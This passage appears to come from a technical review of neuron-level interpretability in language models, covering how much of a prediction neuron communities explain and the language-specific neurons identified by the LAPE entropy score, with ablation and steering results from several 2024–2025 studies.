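Scores without a gradient do no better than shuffled communities. This agrees with the audit's result for mean activation, although the test is quite different. Shuffled communities are a hard baseline to beat, because they contain units that the activation-times-gradient score had already selected, assigned to the wrong groups within each layer. A baseline of arbitrary units would probably have scored lower. The shuffling shows that about 7 of the 9.94 points depend on grouping the right units together.

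With the full 10 million prompts, communities explained 10.3% of new prompts. A prompt counts as explained if one community accounts for the contribution of at least one layer, even if it doesn't account for the whole prediction. Requiring at least four layers lowers the figure to 8.7%, and at least twelve lowers it to 3.3%. About 42% of the communities complete common phrases such as "each other", according to automatic labels, which may be wrong.

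The best available estimate for a model of this size is that a short list of neurons is enough for at least part of a prediction about one time in ten. The low coverage doesn't prove that the other 90% of prompts depend on widely distributed processing, because the method looks only at the last token, puts each unit in only one community per run, and can miss behaviours that are rare in its data.

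### Neurons for one language

In multilingual models, researchers have ranked neurons by how strongly they favour one language. Most of this work uses a score from Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, called language activation probability entropy (LAPE). For each feed-forward unit, it measures the share $p_k$ of tokens in language *k* on which the activation is above zero. It then rescales these shares to add up to 1 and computes their entropy:

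$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_{j} p_j}, \qquad \mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k$$

Entropy ranges from 0, for a unit active in only one language, to log 7 (about 1.95), for a unit equally active in all seven of Tang's languages. Tang and colleagues took the 1% of units with the lowest entropy, provided they were active often enough in at least one language. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, this gave about 23,000 units, mostly in the first and last few layers. Each language had roughly 5,000 to 6,200 units, except English, which had 836.

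They zeroed each language's units in turn, and GPT-4 rated the model's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10. The intact model's ratings ranged from 2.86 for Japanese to 4.30 for Chinese. The table shows how many points each rating rose or fell.

| Neurons zeroed | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.16 | −0.17 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
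| Chinese | −1.84 | −0.63 | −0.55 | −0.06 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| French | −0.61 | −1.69 | −1.22 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.10 |
| Spanish | −0.79 | −1.62 | −1.50 | −0.56 | −0.82 | −0.30 |
| Vietnamese | −0.37 | −1.00 | −1.02 | −0.96 | −0.57 | −0.12 |
| Indonesian | −0.63 | −1.09 | −0.84 | −0.49 | −1.32 | −0.06 |
| Japanese | −1.09 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.21 | −0.79 | −1.02 |

Each language's score drops most when its own units are removed, by 1.4 points on average. Removing another language's units lowers the score by 0.6 points on average, while removing random units barely changes it. The units are therefore only partly language-specific. The French score drops about as much without the Spanish units as without the French ones. The random units weren't matched by layer, so some of the drop that isn't language-specific may come from the sensitivity of the first and last layers.

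Some of the overlap between languages may reflect their scripts more than their grammar. Chinese and Japanese share about a quarter of their units, which Tang's team attribute to the characters the two languages have in common. When the team zeroed the units for Simplified Chinese, the model gave one answer in a mixture of Traditional characters and English.

The selection also depends on choices unrelated to the model, such as which languages are compared. Suppose a unit is active on 60% of French tokens and 3% each of Chinese and Japanese tokens. With only these three languages, its entropy is 0.37. If Spanish, Italian and Portuguese are added, and the unit is also active on 60% of tokens in each, its entropy rises to 1.48 and it may drop off the list. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) warns that the results depend heavily on the thresholds.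 *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that LAPE can count a unit as language-specific even if several languages share it. In *Language Arithmetics* (2025), the researchers varied the share of units they kept from 1% to 5%.

### Can language neurons improve a model?

Tang's team had some success in controlling which language a model answers in. LLaMA-2 often replies in English to questions in other languages. When the team raised a language's units to their average activation for that language, the share of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 60% to 97% for Vietnamese. They also report better answers, but this is less certain because the ratings changed by between −0.13 and +0.51 points, and zeroing random units had moved one rating by 0.26.

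In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) asked whether such units could make a model better at a task. They trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on English examples of two tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and answering questions about a passage. They then tested the models in languages such as Hindi, Urdu and Vietnamese while holding each language's units at a fixed value, such as their average activation on Wikipedia text in that language.

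Nothing helped consistently, and the best gain on the first task was 0.6 points. Additional training of only the language's units didn't help either, and training randomly chosen units gave similar results. Holding a unit at its average switches the language "on" but, like mean ablation, also removes whatever the unit would have contributed about the particular sentence, which may be one reason the intervention didn't help consistently.

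The team compared LAPE, which counts how often a unit's activation exceeds zero, with their own ranking, which counts how often it exceeds a high percentile of the activations. The printed formula computes that percentile from the same unit in the same language. This would give every unit a score of 10%, so the code presumably does something else. The two methods selected mostly different units. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on the question-answering task.

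| Model and language | Unchanged | LAPE units at zero | LAPE units at average | Percentile units at zero | Percentile units at average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Vietnamese | 41 | 32 | 40 | 42 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1, Hindi | 38 | 23 | 40 | 38 | 34 |
| Llama 3.1, Chinese | 56 | 33 | 10 | 55 | 61 |
| Mistral Nemo, Vietnamese | 39 | 13 | 42 | 39 | 11 |
| Mistral Nemo, Hindi | 38 | 22 | 35 | 33 | 26 |
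| Mistral Nemo, Chinese | 47 | 14 | 24 | 48 | 46 |

Mondal and colleagues conclude that zeroing the units doesn't degrade performance much and that setting them to zero may not really switch them off. Their figures for LAPE contradict this. Zeroing the LAPE units lowered question-answering scores by 20 points on average, compared with less than 1 point for the percentile units. On judging sentence pairs, zeroing the LAPE units lowered scores by at most 1.5 points. The difference between the tasks makes sense if these units mainly help to produce words in a language, because question answering requires words from the passage, while judging sentence pairs requires only a category.

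So LAPE finds units that the model needs for a language, but adjusting them doesn't give the model an ability it lacks. Other researchers have studied units that languages share. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) uses them to choose a better-resourced language as a bridge, although it cites evidence that similar languages don't always share many neurons. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* identifies units that move hidden vectors between language-specific regions and a region shared by all languages. Many of these units aren't specific to any language, so a ranking by language preference would miss them.
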